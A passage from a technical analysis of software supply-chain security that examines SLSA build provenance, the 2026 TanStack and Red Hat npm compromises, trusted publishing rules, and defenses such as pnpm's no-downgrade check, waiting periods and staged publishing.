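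- One build must not be able to inject false entries into a cache that another build uses. The bundle-size run did this to the release runs.
- A build must not be able to access the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance. Code in the release job took the identity token, which was enough to sign with.
- One build must not be able to persist or influence the environment of a later build. The attacker's files outlived the bundle-size run and were on the release machine eight hours later.

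The cache and persistence requirements overlap here, since the attacker's files survived from one run to the next only through the cache. The secrets requirement is more debatable, because GitHub gave the job the token on purpose, so the token was not a platform secret in the way GitHub's own keys are. But Level 3 also requires that the build have no access to the signer, and a job that can obtain its own signing certificate and write its own statement clearly fails that requirement.

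The reports of a Level 3 failure were wrong. SLSA has an interest in this conclusion, because such a failure would have discredited its specification, but the facts in TanStack's account support it. GitHub also states in its documentation that its artifact attestations alone provide only Level 2.

If Alder had required Level 3 for every npm package it used and listed GitHub's ordinary builder at Level 2, its gate would have blocked all 84 malicious versions. It would also have blocked every genuine TanStack release from that builder.

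GitHub has since closed the route the attacker took. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced in June that runs that use the main branch's cache can read it but not write to it if an outsider can trigger them. Earlier that month, GitHub changed its standard tool for fetching source code to refuse the common ways of running a fork's code under pull_request_target, though project owners can opt out of that protection.

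These changes don't amount to Level 3 isolation, which requires that no build can poison the cache for another. They keep strangers from writing to the cache, but runs that start from a push, a schedule or a manual command can still write to the main branch's cache. If Alder runs a nightly test job that downloads a malicious dependency, the dependency could leave a false entry for the release job to restore.

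According to Masiero, in *After cyberattacks*, TanStack didn't wait for GitHub before disabling all its GitHub Actions caches and replacing the pull_request_target trigger with workflow_run. Disabling the caches was probably the more important step against this attack, because until June GitHub also let workflow_run jobs write to the cache when they followed a pull request from a fork.

### What isolation leaves open

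SLSA's claim that Level 3 would have blocked the attack depends on two protections, neither of which is enough alone. Separate caches would have kept the attacker's files out of the release job, and a signer outside the job would have kept the files from obtaining a certificate even if they had got in.

If GitHub had kept the token out of reach but left the cache shared, the attack on 11 May would have failed only by luck. The malicious files broke TanStack's tests, so the workflow skipped its publishing step. If the tests had passed, the workflow could have packed the poisoned files and published them as a normal release. According to TanStack's postmortem, these packages would have looked cleaner than the ones the malware uploaded, and a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

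If every run had its own cache but code in the release job could still access the token, the attacker could no longer use the bundle-size job. He could instead compromise a library that TanStack's build depends on and wait for the release job to download it. His code would then run in that job and could take the token as before.

With both protections in place, the compromised library still runs during the build, because the build runs its dependencies' code. The library can't reach the signer or affect other builds, but it can alter the compiled files before the job hands them over. The platform then signs accurate provenance for a malicious package. In the notation above, Level 3 protects *e* from other builds and leaves *c* and *d* to the producer. SLSA explicitly makes an artifact's level independent of its dependencies' levels.

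| How malicious code gets into the build | Does Level 3 isolation keep it out? | What the attacker can get signed |
|---|---|---|
| Another run poisons a shared cache | Yes | Nothing by this route |
| The build downloads a malicious dependency | No | Malicious output of that build |
| A developer merges malicious source code | No | Malicious output of every build from that source |
| Someone edits the build instructions | No | Malicious output of every build that uses them |
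| An intruder controls the build platform | No | Any statement the platform can sign |

Isolation still limits the damage considerably in the middle three rows. The attacker can corrupt only the outputs of builds that run his code, and he can't steal a signing credential. At TanStack, one identity token authorised both the signing certificate and the upload to npm. If the signer is separate but the job can still upload, malicious code can publish a package without valid provenance, but a gate that requires provenance will reject that package.

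Isolation also helps investigators after an attack. If the provenance comes from a protected part of the platform, Alder's investigators can rely on it to find the commit and run that produced a malicious image, then look for the bad dependency or change. If build code can write its own provenance, they have to check the parts of the statement that the certificate doesn't cover against other records.

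### Trust in a shared workflow

To reach Level 3, projects on GitHub have to change how they build. GitHub's documentation recommends moving the build into a reusable workflow, a set of build instructions that many repositories can call but not alter. Alder's platform team might keep one called build.yml in its own repository. The pricing service's release.yml would then pass a few declared settings to build.yml, which would compile the code and produce the provenance.

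With the reusable workflow, a developer on the pricing team can no longer add a step that runs beside the signing client. If the gate requires build.yml as the signer, he can't replace it with his own workflow either. Consumers now trust whoever controls the shared instructions, whereas at Level 2, according to SLSA, they trust each developer who can influence the build.

For Alder, this replaces 40 release jobs with one workflow. The platform team can review build.yml closely, restrict who may change it and fix a weakness once for the whole company. But anyone who can change build.yml can now add malicious code to all 40 services, and the services' provenance will still correctly name the workflow that the gate requires. Alder can reduce this risk by listing an exact reviewed version of build.yml in its policy, so edited versions fail until someone approves them. It would then need to restrict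 who can change the policy as carefully as who can change the workflow.

Moving the instructions to build.yml is also not enough in itself. GitHub writes that reusable workflows *can* provide isolation, but the result depends on how the platform team writes build.yml. The pricing service's own scripts and dependencies still have to run during compilation, so if build.yml compiles and signs in the same job, the identity token is as exposed as it was in release.yml. The workflow needs to compile and sign in separate jobs on separate machines, and the signing job must not execute any of the service's code. If build.yml restores a cache that other workflows can write to, an attacker can use the TanStack route again.

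### A dishonest operator

None of these protections guards against the company that runs the build platform. A dishonest GitHub could alter Alder's image during compilation, or skip the build and sign provenance for a file of its choosing. An intruder with the same access could insert malicious code during compilation, as the SolarWinds implant did, but in every customer's builds at once.

SLSA accepts this dependence in one of its guiding principles, which says that some platforms always need to be trusted, so it is better to examine a few carefully and check their many outputs automatically. This is reasonable for most customers. GitHub has more to lose from a forged build than Alder's own developers do, and more resources for protecting a signing service. But misjudging one platform affects everyone who relies on it.

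SLSA is drafting a build environment track that would reduce this dependence. It would require evidence of how the operator made the machine image a build runs on, how the platform started that image, and which hardware it used. Customers could then verify parts of *e* that they now take on trust. The alternative is to compare the platform's output with that of a rebuilder, an independent party that builds the same source on its own machines.

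### The alert that nobody had set up

TanStack's two release runs produced one clear sign of trouble. npm received new packages from each run a few seconds before it ended, even though the tests failed, the workflow skipped its publishing step, and GitHub marked the run as a failure.

| Event on 11 May (UTC) | Earlier run | Later run |
|---|---|---|
| Run starts | 19:15:44 | 19:16:22 |
| npm receives malicious packages | 19:20:39 | 19:26:14 |
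| Run ends in failure | 19:20:47 | 19:26:20 |

A run that skips its publishing step shouldn't publish anything. TanStack had no internal alert for one that did, and learned of the attack from an outside researcher. The gate can't detect the discrepancy from the provenance, because the malware signed it before the run had an outcome. The provenance does contain the run number, so a separate monitor could look up the run on GitHub after it finished. According to SLSA, standard verification tools don't do this.

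SLSA estimates that an alert on packages from failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes and could have shortened the exposure by hours. The detection estimate fits the timeline, but the saving of hours is doubtful. The researcher reported the attack at about 19:50, half an hour after the first malicious upload, so an alert could have brought detection forward by at most half an hour. The longer delay came afterwards, because npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw a package that other packages depend on. Nearly all the affected packages had dependents, so TanStack had to wait for npm's security staff to remove them.

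If an automatic monitor had cancelled all running release jobs when the earlier run failed, it might have prevented half of the malicious versions. The malware in the later run did not upload anything until five and a half minutes after that failure. Cancelling the jobs would not have helped anyone who had already installed one of the other versions.

An alert on failed runs would also have missed the attack if the attacker had been careful to leave the tests intact, because both runs would have succeeded. A stricter monitor would compare each package on npm with the publishing step that should have uploaded it, and TanStack proposed a check of this kind after the attack. It would catch malware that uploads packages directly, even when the run succeeds, but not a poisoned release that went through the normal publishing step.

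npm now offers a way to stop a release before users can install it. With staged publishing, which GitHub introduced in May 2026, a new version waits until a maintainer approves it with a second authentication factor. A stolen identity token is then no longer enough to publish. Projects have to opt in, and the protection is only as good as the maintainer's attention. Forty-two unplanned releases from a failed run would probably have made a maintainer suspicious, whereas a single poisoned version of a release he was expecting might not.

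## Accurate attestations that the policy misreads

On 1 June 2026, three weeks after the TanStack attack, someone published malicious versions of Red Hat's npm packages. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, counts at least 32 packages and roughly 90 versions. Their provenance was valid, but it listed branches that the attacker had created and deleted within about a minute, whereas the provenance of TanStack's malicious packages listed the main branch, as a genuine release would. A consumer who compared the listed branch with the project's usual release branch would have refused the Red Hat packages.

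### The attack on Red Hat's packages

The packages are JavaScript libraries for the web interface of Red Hat's Hybrid Cloud Console. The attacker controlled a Red Hat employee's GitHub account, which could create branches in the company's repositories. The account couldn't push directly to main, because branch protection required a reviewed pull request. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) reconstructs how the attacker published without changing main.

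He pushed a new branch with a random name beginning with "oidc-", containing his own workflow file under the same filename as the repository's real release workflow. The workflow was set to run after a push to any branch, so the push that created the branch also started the job. The job obtained an identity token from GitHub and used it to upload malicious packages to npm, with automatically generated provenance. The nine branches that BoostSecurity recovered had lasted between 1 and 73 seconds.

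Each malicious package ran a credential-stealing script during installation. Red Hat removed most of the packages within two hours of publication, according to Help Net Security's *Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud malware wave* (2026), but BoostSecurity traced the account's pushes until 20:24 UTC, nine and a half hours after the first. Some of those pushes put malware on ordinary feature branches, where it would run when a developer opened the branch in an editor. A provenance check can't catch this malware because the code never becomes a package.

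BoostSecurity also published the main entries from the provenance of one malicious package, version 3.6.1 of @redhat-cloud-services/types.

| Entry | Value in the malicious package's provenance | Does it match a genuine release? |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | RedHatInsights/frontend-components | Yes |
| Workflow | ci.yaml | Yes, but only the filename |
| Ref | refs/heads/oidc-61fff775 | No, the branch lasted about a second |
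| Commit | 8bf05125 | No, it was the tip of that branch |

Every entry is true. npm has since withdrawn the package, but the record remains in Sigstore's public log.

Hartman groups the Red Hat attack with TanStack's, describing both as build pipelines subverted from within. That seems misleading, because Red Hat's real release workflow never ran. At TanStack, the attacker's files got into a genuine release run, and better isolation between builds could have kept them out. Isolation would have made no difference at Red Hat, because a builder at SLSA Build Level 3 would have run the attacker's branch as instructed and signed the same accurate statement about it.

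### What Red Hat confirmed and what BoostSecurity inferred

Red Hat confirmed only part of this account. In early June, Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) preliminarily found that someone had used a compromised GitHub account to push unauthorised commits to the company's repositories. Red Hat also said it had not released the console while the malicious versions were available, and that its release process strips installation scripts from packages before they reach the console. The bulletin doesn't describe how Red Hat had configured npm publishing.

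BoostSecurity used GitHub's activity records and Sigstore's log to establish that npm had accepted uploads from arbitrary branches. It inferred that Red Hat's configuration required no GitHub environment, but says it hadn't seen the settings. An environment is a named set of rules that a job must satisfy before it can proceed, such as running from a particular branch or getting a person's approval.

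The same behaviour has at least two other possible explanations. Red Hat may have required an environment but set no branch rules on it. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* (2026), a post on a developer's blog, notes that such an environment offers no protection, because the attacker writes the workflow file and can name the environment in it, and GitHub will grant it. Red Hat could also have had suitable rules that the attacker removed, if the stolen account had administrator rights. The blog reports that attackers in the same June campaign did remove branch protection from some repositories. There is therefore strong evidence that no effective branch restriction was in force when the packages were published, but weaker evidence of why.

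### The registry's decision and the consumer's decision

A package like this can do harm only if the registry lets a job upload a file under the package's name and a consumer then installs or runs that file. Trusted publishing, which TanStack also used, governs only whether the registry accepts the upload.

To set it up for GitHub, a maintainer enters an organisation, a repository and a workflow filename, according to npm's documentation. The maintainer may also enter the name of an environment. If *t* is the identity token that a job presents, and *r* and *w* are the repository and filename on record, npm applies this rule when no environment is set:

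publish(*t*) if and only if repository(*t*) = *r* ∧ filename(*t*) = *w*

The rule doesn't check the ref, although the token includes it. By default, the token's subject field contains both the repository and the branch, as an example from GitHub (2026) shows. In guidance for registries, Larson of the Python Software Foundation illustrates the check with a pattern that accepts any text after the repository's name, so the branch doesn't affect the result.

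The rule also does not cover the contents of the workflow file. The maintainer registers a filename, and anyone who can push a branch can create a file with that name. The Python registry PyPI used the same fields as npm, and its documentation page *Security model and considerations* explains that if someone renames one workflow file to the name of another, the token looks the same as before except for details such as the ref. It also warns that anyone who can commit to a repository can by default change how its publishing workflow starts. The Red Hat attacker exploited this known property of the design, so npm had no ordinary bug to fix.

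A maintainer can add the missing branch check with two optional settings, both of which are needed for it to work. One is an environment name entered on npm, and the other is a GitHub rule that only jobs from main may use that environment. If a job on a throwaway branch requests the environment, GitHub blocks it, and npm rejects any upload whose token doesn't contain the environment's name.

Consumers can't see whether a maintainer has done this. If Alder installs a package because npm accepted it, Alder relies on whatever rule the maintainer chose. But the provenance contains the ref, so Alder can apply a stricter rule of its own.

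### One attack under four policies

Suppose a consumer checks the provenance of each malicious package before installing it. The table compares four increasingly strict policies on three attacks from 2026. The third, on the dforge-mcp package, took place in September.

| Consumer's policy | Red Hat, 1 June | TanStack, 11 May | dforge-mcp, 9 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid provenance | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
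| Expected repository | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Expected repository and workflow filename | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Expected repository, workflow and protected ref (main) | **Refuses** | Accepts | Accepts |

The first policy establishes only that some recognised job produced the package. The second would stop a build from a fork, but the Red Hat attacker could push to the real repository. The third stops a build from some other workflow, such as debug.yml. It adds no protection against someone who can push branches, because he can give his own workflow the expected filename.

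The fourth policy refuses the Red Hat packages because their ref is refs/heads/oidc-61fff775, not refs/heads/main. Alder's gate would refuse an equivalent image both because the ref is missing from *F* and because the certified identity, which ends with the ref, is missing from *K*. If Alder had shortened its entry in *K* to "release.yml in alder/pricing, at any ref", only the check on *F* would refuse the image.

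SLSA offers a second version of the fourth policy, in which the verifier accepts a commit only if it is in the history of an expected branch. This suits projects that release from tags, where every release has a new ref. This version would also have refused the Red Hat packages. The security company Wiz, quoted by Help Net Security, found that the attacker had pushed orphan commits, which have no earlier commit and so share no history with main. However, the verifier must look up the repository's history, because the provenance contains only the commit's hash.

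If Alder's policy accepts any tag that begins with "v", an attacker with push access can satisfy it by creating a tag called v9.9.9 on their own commit. PyPI recommends rules that let only maintainers create such tags.

The word "protected" in the fourth policy also goes beyond what the provenance can establish. The provenance records that a build ran from main, but not whether main required a review at the time or whether someone had just switched the requirement off. BoostSecurity suggests verification tools show whether the ref was protected, which would need evidence from the source-control system as well as the builder.

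*Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the security company CloudSEK's findings on the dforge-mcp attack. The attacker used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes and could push straight to main. They changed three lines of the release workflow so that any push to main would start it, then rewrote the workflow so it could publish unattended. The malicious version was the latest one on npm for about 35 minutes. Its provenance named the right repository and workflow, the main branch, and the attacker's own commit.

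A strict ref check therefore helps only if getting a commit onto the named branch is harder than pushing a new branch. Red Hat's main branch met that condition. Many packages have a single maintainer, and BoostSecurity concedes that pinning the ref doesn't fully solve their problem, because nobody else reviews the changes. It argues that the attacker could no longer use a throwaway branch and would have to work more slowly and visibly. The attack would be more visible, but dforge-mcp suggests that the delay can be short. Strict ref checks also refuse genuine releases from branches the policy's author didn't expect.

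### An old image with genuine provenance

At Red Hat, the provenance contained the decisive entry, but the usual checks ignored it. A policy can also fail because it depends on a conclusion that no entry supports.

Suppose Alder released a pricing image in March with a flaw that lets outsiders run commands on the server, and fixed it in May. The cluster deploys whichever image is labeled "stable". An attacker who gains write access to Alder's image registry moves that label from the current image to the March one. The March image still has its genuine attestation and the gate's rule ignores age, so the cluster starts the flawed image and the attacker exploits it without having forged or built anything.

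The specifications don't guarantee protection against this kind of replay. The in-toto statement format has no field for an expiry date or a notice that a newer version exists. SLSA provenance describes only the build, so the March image's provenance is still accurate. A registry can cause the same problem by withholding the fixed version, so that clients fall back on an older one. Version 1.0 of SLSA's threat list treats a registry that stops serving an artifact as out of scope.

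Alder would be wrong to treat proof that it built an image as proof that it still wants to run it. Setting a minimum acceptable release for each service, and raising it whenever Alder fixes a serious flaw, would work better than an age limit. With a limit of 90 days, the gate would accept the March image for weeks after the fix, and it would refuse the current image if the pricing team went four months without a release. With a minimum release, engineers could still return to last week's image when a new release fails, as long as that image meets the minimum.

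Public packages have a similar weakness. On npm, a label called a dist-tag determines which version users get when they don't ask for a particular one. npm now lets maintainers give a trusted workflow permission to move these labels, although the permission is off by default. An attacker who controls such a workflow could direct users to an old, flawed version whose provenance is genuine. Staged publishing, which holds each new version for a maintainer's approval, wouldn't prevent this because the attacker doesn't publish a new version.

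### A signed statement of another type

A build job may sign several kinds of statement. Suppose release.yml also scans the database image that Alder gets from an outside vendor, and signs the scan report as an in-toto attestation. The attestation's subject is the digest of the vendor's image, and its certificate names release.yml in alder/pricing at refs/heads/main because that job signed it.

Suppose the gate takes the repository and ref from the certificate and does not check the predicate. It finds a valid signature, the expected identity and a matching digest, so it treats the scan report as provenance and admits the vendor's image as Alder's own work. It would admit the image even if the report listed ten critical flaws.

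The in-toto format already has the field that prevents this error. The predicate type identifies what kind of claim the statement makes, and a verifier needs it to interpret the rest. SLSA's threat list likewise tells the verifier to require provenance, which a signed scan report doesn't satisfy. The gate's rule needs one more condition:

type(*s*) = SLSA provenance

The policy has to include this condition, and the verifying software has to apply it correctly. The policy should also specify the version of the provenance format, because the entries' names and locations vary between versions.

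People make the same mistake when they read a registry's web pages. PyPI accepts two types of attestation, SLSA build provenance and PyPI Publish. A PyPI Publish attestation confirms that a trusted publisher uploaded the file. In November 2026, PyPI introduced a security tab that labels a release "full provenance" if every file has an attestation of either type (PyPI, 2026). A release can therefore get the label without any signed evidence about the commit or the build.

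Suppose a developer at Alder builds a Python library on her laptop, stores the file, and has a trusted job upload it. The publish attestation correctly identifies the upload job. If Alder's policy treats that attestation as build provenance, it will wrongly record the library as built on GitHub. The security tab shows the attestation type for each file, so a careful reader can distinguish a publish attestation from build provenance, but a policy that relies on the label alone can't.

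Before PyPI redesigned its pages, researchers funded by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) interviewed maintainers, security researchers and package users. OpenSSF's *Clearer Security Signals* (2026) reports that a status indicator alone doesn't tell users what an attestation demonstrates, and that less experienced users often lack the context to interpret the details.

### A dependency list with gaps

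After the TanStack attack, Alder's security team wants to know whether any of its images contains one of the 84 malicious versions. Someone searches the provenance of every image for the affected packages, finds none, and reports that Alder is safe.

The search can't support that conclusion. The pricing image's provenance lists one dependency, the commit from alder/pricing, but the build also downloads several hundred npm packages. SLSA permits such gaps because it treats the list's completeness as best effort. The in-toto statement format doesn't guarantee completeness either, because whoever defines the predicate type decides what the predicate contains.

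In the earlier notation, *d* is the set of dependencies that the build downloaded. If the builder records honestly, then

listed(*s*) ⊆ *d*

A malicious package in the list is therefore good evidence that the build used it, but a package's absence is no evidence that the build avoided it. A gate that refuses any image with a known malicious package in the list is still useful, provided nobody treats an accepted image as clean.

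To answer the team's question, Alder needs other records. The repository's lock file, which fixes the exact version of each package, shows what the build should have downloaded. If the build can reach the internet only through a proxy that Alder runs, the proxy's log shows what the build actually downloaded. SLSA suggests fixing each dependency by its digest rather than its version number, which stops a registry or an attacker from substituting a different file under the same version.

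Even a complete list of build dependencies would leave out software that the artifact loads at runtime. If the pricing service downloads a currency plug-in when it starts, the plug-in isn't part of the image, so the image's provenance doesn't cover it. SLSA advises checking the provenance of such runtime dependencies separately.

### What npm and PyPI changed afterwards

npm changed the default for new trusted publishers in September 2026. Under GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), a new configuration can only stage a package unless the maintainer also allows direct publishing. A maintainer can't approve a staged version until npm has finished scanning it for malware. BoostSecurity believes that staged publishing would have stopped the Red Hat attack, and this seems right as long as the attacker couldn't also approve the release. Configurations from before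 the change keep their old permissions, so packages that already published directly can continue to do so.

The same update lets each package have several configurations, and npm accepts a job that matches any one of them. A maintainer who adds the missing branch check through a new configuration with a protected environment also has to delete the old configuration, because a job on a throwaway branch can still match it. npm's form for GitHub still has no branch field, so the environment remains the only way to restrict the ref.

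npm also gives each new configuration two days to complete a successful publication, after which it expires. The first publication ties the configuration to the repository's permanent identity, which a later owner of the same repository name wouldn't have. This closes a different gap from the one at Red Hat, where the repository was the right one.

PyPI's first change after the attack was to block new files on releases more than two weeks old, which *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) announced in July. A Python release can consist of several files for different systems. Before the change, an attacker with a stolen token or compromised workflow could have added a malicious file to a version that users had trusted for years. PyPI knew of no such attack and believed this was because attackers hadn't noticed the possibility. The limit doesn't stop an attacker from replaying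 an old file or publishing a malicious new version.

The November redesign also added warnings for releases with incomplete or inconsistent provenance, and for those whose provenance has changed or disappeared since earlier releases. Comparing a release with the project's own history could help users who don't know which repository or workflow to expect. A warning about changed provenance would expose a throwaway branch only if PyPI also compares refs. PyPI acknowledges that many warnings will have innocent explanations, and the warnings won't reach an automated installer that never opens the web page.

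## What stricter acceptance rules catch and what they block

Alder can write down the repository, workflow and branch it expects for its own pricing image. It can't easily do the same for the several hundred npm packages that the image's build downloads, because nobody at Alder knows how each of those projects makes its releases. Alder could instead compare each release's provenance with that of the package's earlier releases, which SLSA calls trust on first use. The verifier accepts the first version as it is, then alerts on any difference.

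### Refusing weaker evidence than before

pnpm, a package manager for JavaScript, added a rule of this kind in November 2025. The setting is called no-downgrade and is off by default. In version 10 of pnpm, a release that came through trusted publishing ranks highest, one with only provenance ranks next, and one with neither ranks lowest. pnpm refuses a release *v* if any earlier release *u* of the same package ranks higher:

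refuse(*v*) if and only if there is some *u* such that date(*u*) < date(*v*) ∧ rank(*u*) > rank(*v*)

According to pnpm's *Dependency Resolution Settings*, pnpm uses only the publication date, not the version number, to decide which releases are earlier. It ignores prereleases when it checks a stable release, so a beta with strong evidence can't block the stable versions that follow it.

The rule targets attackers who steal a maintainer's npm account or upload token and publish from their own machines. In March 2026, someone took over the npm account of the lead maintainer of axios, a widely used library for web requests, and published two malicious versions. Unlike earlier versions, these did not come through the project's trusted publisher. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) replayed the attack and found that the rule refuses both malicious versions.

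The study measures the rule's costs as well as its catches, using four sets of data:

- Live installs of 1,997 npm packages with the rule switched on. They comprise the 1,000 most downloaded packages and 997 drawn at random from recently updated ones.
- Twelve documented attacks with stolen credentials, from 2018 to 2026, which produced 41 malicious releases. The registries had removed these releases, so Santos-Grueiro reconstructed their evidence from advisories and postmortems.
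- A census of every npm malware advisory in GitHub's database from April 2023 to September 2026, covering 1,654 attacked packages.
- The release histories of 1,181 packages from five registries (npm, PyPI, Maven Central, crates.io and RubyGems).

The study excludes attackers who control a project's build workflow, as at TanStack and Red Hat, because they can publish with the usual evidence. The census contains 119 malicious versions that attackers published through a project's own trusted publisher, and the rule flags none of them.

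### A security fix that looks like an attack

With the rule on, pnpm 10 could not install 16 of the 1,000 popular packages (1.6%) or 76 of the 997 recently updated ones (7.6%). The second figure is less certain, and a fresh sample a week later gave 9.2%. In most cases, pnpm had refused one of the package's dependencies, so a single release could break many installs. The 92 failures came from 34 releases, and one of these, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of the 16 among popular packages.

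semver is a library for comparing version numbers, with about a billion downloads a week. In June 2023, the project fixed a flaw that let crafted text stall a program, and released the fix as 7.5.2 with provenance. A maintainer then backported the fix, which means applying it to an older line of versions for users who haven't moved to the new one. The maintainer published this backport, 6.3.1, by hand in July, without provenance. Because pnpm goes by date, it compares 6.3.1 with 7.5.2 and refuses the security fix as a "possible package takeover". No 6.x release has followed, so the block has never cleared.

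A pnpm user proposed comparing releases only within the same major version, which would let semver 6.3.1 through. A pnpm maintainer replied that someone with a stolen token can publish on any release line. The axios attacker did this on an old line, where the project's maintainers had published version 0.30.3 without provenance. The attacker published 0.30.4 from the same account, also without provenance, so a comparison within that line accepts both. The account's email address differed between the two releases because the attacker had changed it, but the attacker could have left it unchanged.

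The table shows what happens to the failed installs, and to the 17 malicious releases that no-downgrade flags, under looser versions of the rule.

| Version of the rule | Popular installs that fail | Recently updated installs that fail | Malicious releases refused, of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with all earlier releases | 16 | 76 | 17 |
| Compare only within the same line | At least 2 | At least 31 | 14 |
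| Compare with all, but skip releases over 30 days old | 0 | 19 | 16 |

The 30-day cutoff seems to be the best compromise. It allows semver 6.3.1, which is more than three years old, and misses only one malicious release, whose removal time is unknown. But it still blocks a new backport for its first month, when users most need the fix.

The uuid project, which makes a library for generating identifiers, found a better solution. In April 2026 it backported a security fix to three older lines, two through its trusted publisher and one by hand. pnpm refuses only the manual release, 13.0.1. Five days later the project republished the fix through its trusted publisher as 13.0.2, which pnpm accepts. Maintainers can avoid the problem by sending every backport through the usual pipeline, but users can't make them do it.

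Users can exempt a release instead. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that enable the rule, and 994 of them exempt semver 6.3.1 by its exact version. This is fairly safe because pnpm still checks every other semver release. Another 290 repositories exempt whole packages, which is riskier. Anyone who had exempted all of axios because pnpm refused the maintainers' 0.30.3 would also have accepted the attacker's 0.30.4.

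Another package manager, aube, has built-in exemptions from the no-downgrade rule. aube's *Trust policy downgrades* lists 12 packages by name, without version numbers, including semver and eslint-config-prettier. If the exemptions cover every version, as the list suggests, aube skips the check for eslint-config-prettier, which attackers hijacked in 2025. The no-downgrade rule flags all four malicious releases from that attack.

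Recent versions of pnpm can sometimes avoid a failed install by choosing an older release that passes the check. In the study, this allowed installs of one popular package and 12 recently updated packages to succeed. But if the rejected release was a security fix, the older one may still have the flaw.

### What the comparison misses

The no-downgrade rule can flag an attack only if the package's earlier releases carried evidence. In the census, 289 of the 1,654 attacked packages (17.5%) met that condition. This estimate is rough (95% interval 6.5% to 43.9%) because a few large campaigns dominate the data, and excluding two of them lowers it to 9.3%. Both the share and the number of legitimate releases the rule can block should rise as more projects adopt provenance.

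The rule flags 17 of the 41 malicious releases in the reconstructed attacks. All 17 come from the five incidents, out of 12, in which the package already had provenance or attestations.

The attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past the rule by adding evidence. In 13 cases, the package's earlier releases had only provenance, and pnpm checks that provenance exists but not which repository it names. The attacker could have built the malicious release in their own GitHub repository and attached genuine provenance from there. The other two were axios releases, whose attacker controlled the npm account and could have replaced the project's trusted publisher with their own. Most of these attacks happened before pnpm introduced the rule, when attackers had no reason to take the extra step. The 17 catches are therefore a poor guide to how well the rule would work against attackers who expect it.

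### Alerting when the signing identity changes

A verifier can also record who signed earlier releases and raise an alert when a new one has a different signer. Santos-Grueiro calls this an identity pin. For keyless signatures, the pin compares the repository, workflow and ref in the certificate.

A signer pin can catch some attacks that the no-downgrade rule misses. If an attacker attaches provenance from their own repository, the certificate names that repository and the pin raises an alert. On its own, a signer pin flags none of the 41 malicious releases, because it skips releases without a keyless signature and none of the 41 had one. Pinning the npm account that published a release doesn't help much either, because the attackers published from accounts that the packages had used before.

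The larger problem is false alarms. The study examined 165 packages with at least two keyless-signed releases and counted how many would have raised at least one alert.

| What the pin compares | Packages that raise an alert |
|---|---|
| Repository, workflow and ref | 75.8% |
| Repository, workflow and ref, with all tags treated as equal | 30.3% |
| Repository and workflow | 13.9% |
| Repository | 7.9% |

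Projects that release from tags cause most of the trouble. The full identity includes the tag, so it changes with each release, for example from v2.1 to v2.2. Alerts on those changes would arrive with every release, and few people would keep reading them.

Ignoring the ref removes most of the alerts, but it also removes the one entry that revealed the Red Hat attack. Treating all tags as equal while still comparing branches is a reasonable compromise. It would flag a throwaway branch in a project that normally releases from main, though an attacker who can create tags could evade it. It works well on PyPI, where it cuts the share of packages with an alert from 83.7% to 14.0%. On npm, where more projects sign from branches, the share only falls from 67.1% to 48.1%. Santos-Grueiro recommends this compromise, keeping the branch comparison for projects that sign from maintenance branches.

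### Waiting before installing

Under a waiting period, the package manager refuses every release until it has been public for a set time, to give people time to find any malware. This rule doesn't depend on the builder or on any attestation. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* explains that several security companies look for compromised packages, and that npm usually removes them within hours. Since version 11, pnpm has waited one day by default.

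The reconstructed releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have blocked 36 of the 41, more than twice as many as the no-downgrade rule flags. The other five, which were releases of eslint-config-prettier and @rspack/core, stayed online for more than a day, but the no-downgrade rule flags all of them. Together, the two rules would have stopped all 41, provided the attackers added no evidence.

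These were mostly well-known packages, where malware gets noticed quickly. The census covers many obscure ones, and its figures are lower.

| Length of the wait | Reconstructed releases kept out, of 41 | Census versions with an advisory by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 36 | 76% |
| 7 days | 40 | 83% |
| 30 days | 40 | 90% |

The census percentages probably understate the benefit, because an advisory often appears after the registry has already removed the package. Still, some malware clearly lasts longer than a short wait. An attacker could also write malware that does nothing suspicious for its first week, but would lose the quick infections that most of these campaigns relied on.

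Waiting also works against attackers who control the build. Red Hat removed most of its malicious packages within two hours, so a consumer with a strict one-day wait would have avoided those, even though their provenance was valid.

The main drawback is that the wait also delays security fixes. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw is, and Alder's pricing service stays exposed until the wait ends. Extending the wait from one day to seven would have kept out four more of the 41 releases but added six days of exposure after every fix. pnpm lets users exempt an exact version from the wait, so Alder could install an urgent fix immediately. Someone at Alder would have to hear about the fix and check that it was genuine, without the extra day in which others might have spotted a fake.

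Alder should also check how strictly its package manager enforces the wait. By default, if no version in the requested range is old enough, pnpm installs one that is too new. If a user sets the waiting period explicitly, the install fails instead. Some private registries don't supply publication dates, and pnpm skips the waiting period for their packages unless the user changes another setting. It also skips no-downgrade for these packages, with a warning.

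Some users also configure the two rules so that one undermines the other. Of 588 repositories that combine a waiting period with an age cutoff for the no-downgrade check, 157 set a cutoff no longer than the wait. In those 157, a release is already too old for the no-downgrade check by the time pnpm will install it, so the check applies only to packages the user has exempted from waiting.

### Requiring a maintainer's approval

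Staged publishing holds a package in a queue before publication until a maintainer approves it with a second authentication factor. The maintainer can download and inspect the package first. Uploading to the queue needs no second factor, and InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available* (2026) notes that staging works with any type of token, so automated builds can continue unattended.

A thief with a stolen token can therefore still put malware in the queue but can't release it, provided the project also blocks direct publishing. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends limiting the trusted publisher to staging, after which npm rejects direct uploads from that workflow.

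Staged publishing stops protecting a package if the attacker has the maintainer's account and second factor, because he can then approve his own release. In Santos-Grueiro's data, attackers published 20 of the 41 malicious releases with a stolen token alone and the other 21 from an account they had taken over. The study doesn't test staged publishing on these releases, and some attackers who took over accounts may not have been able to pass a second-factor check.

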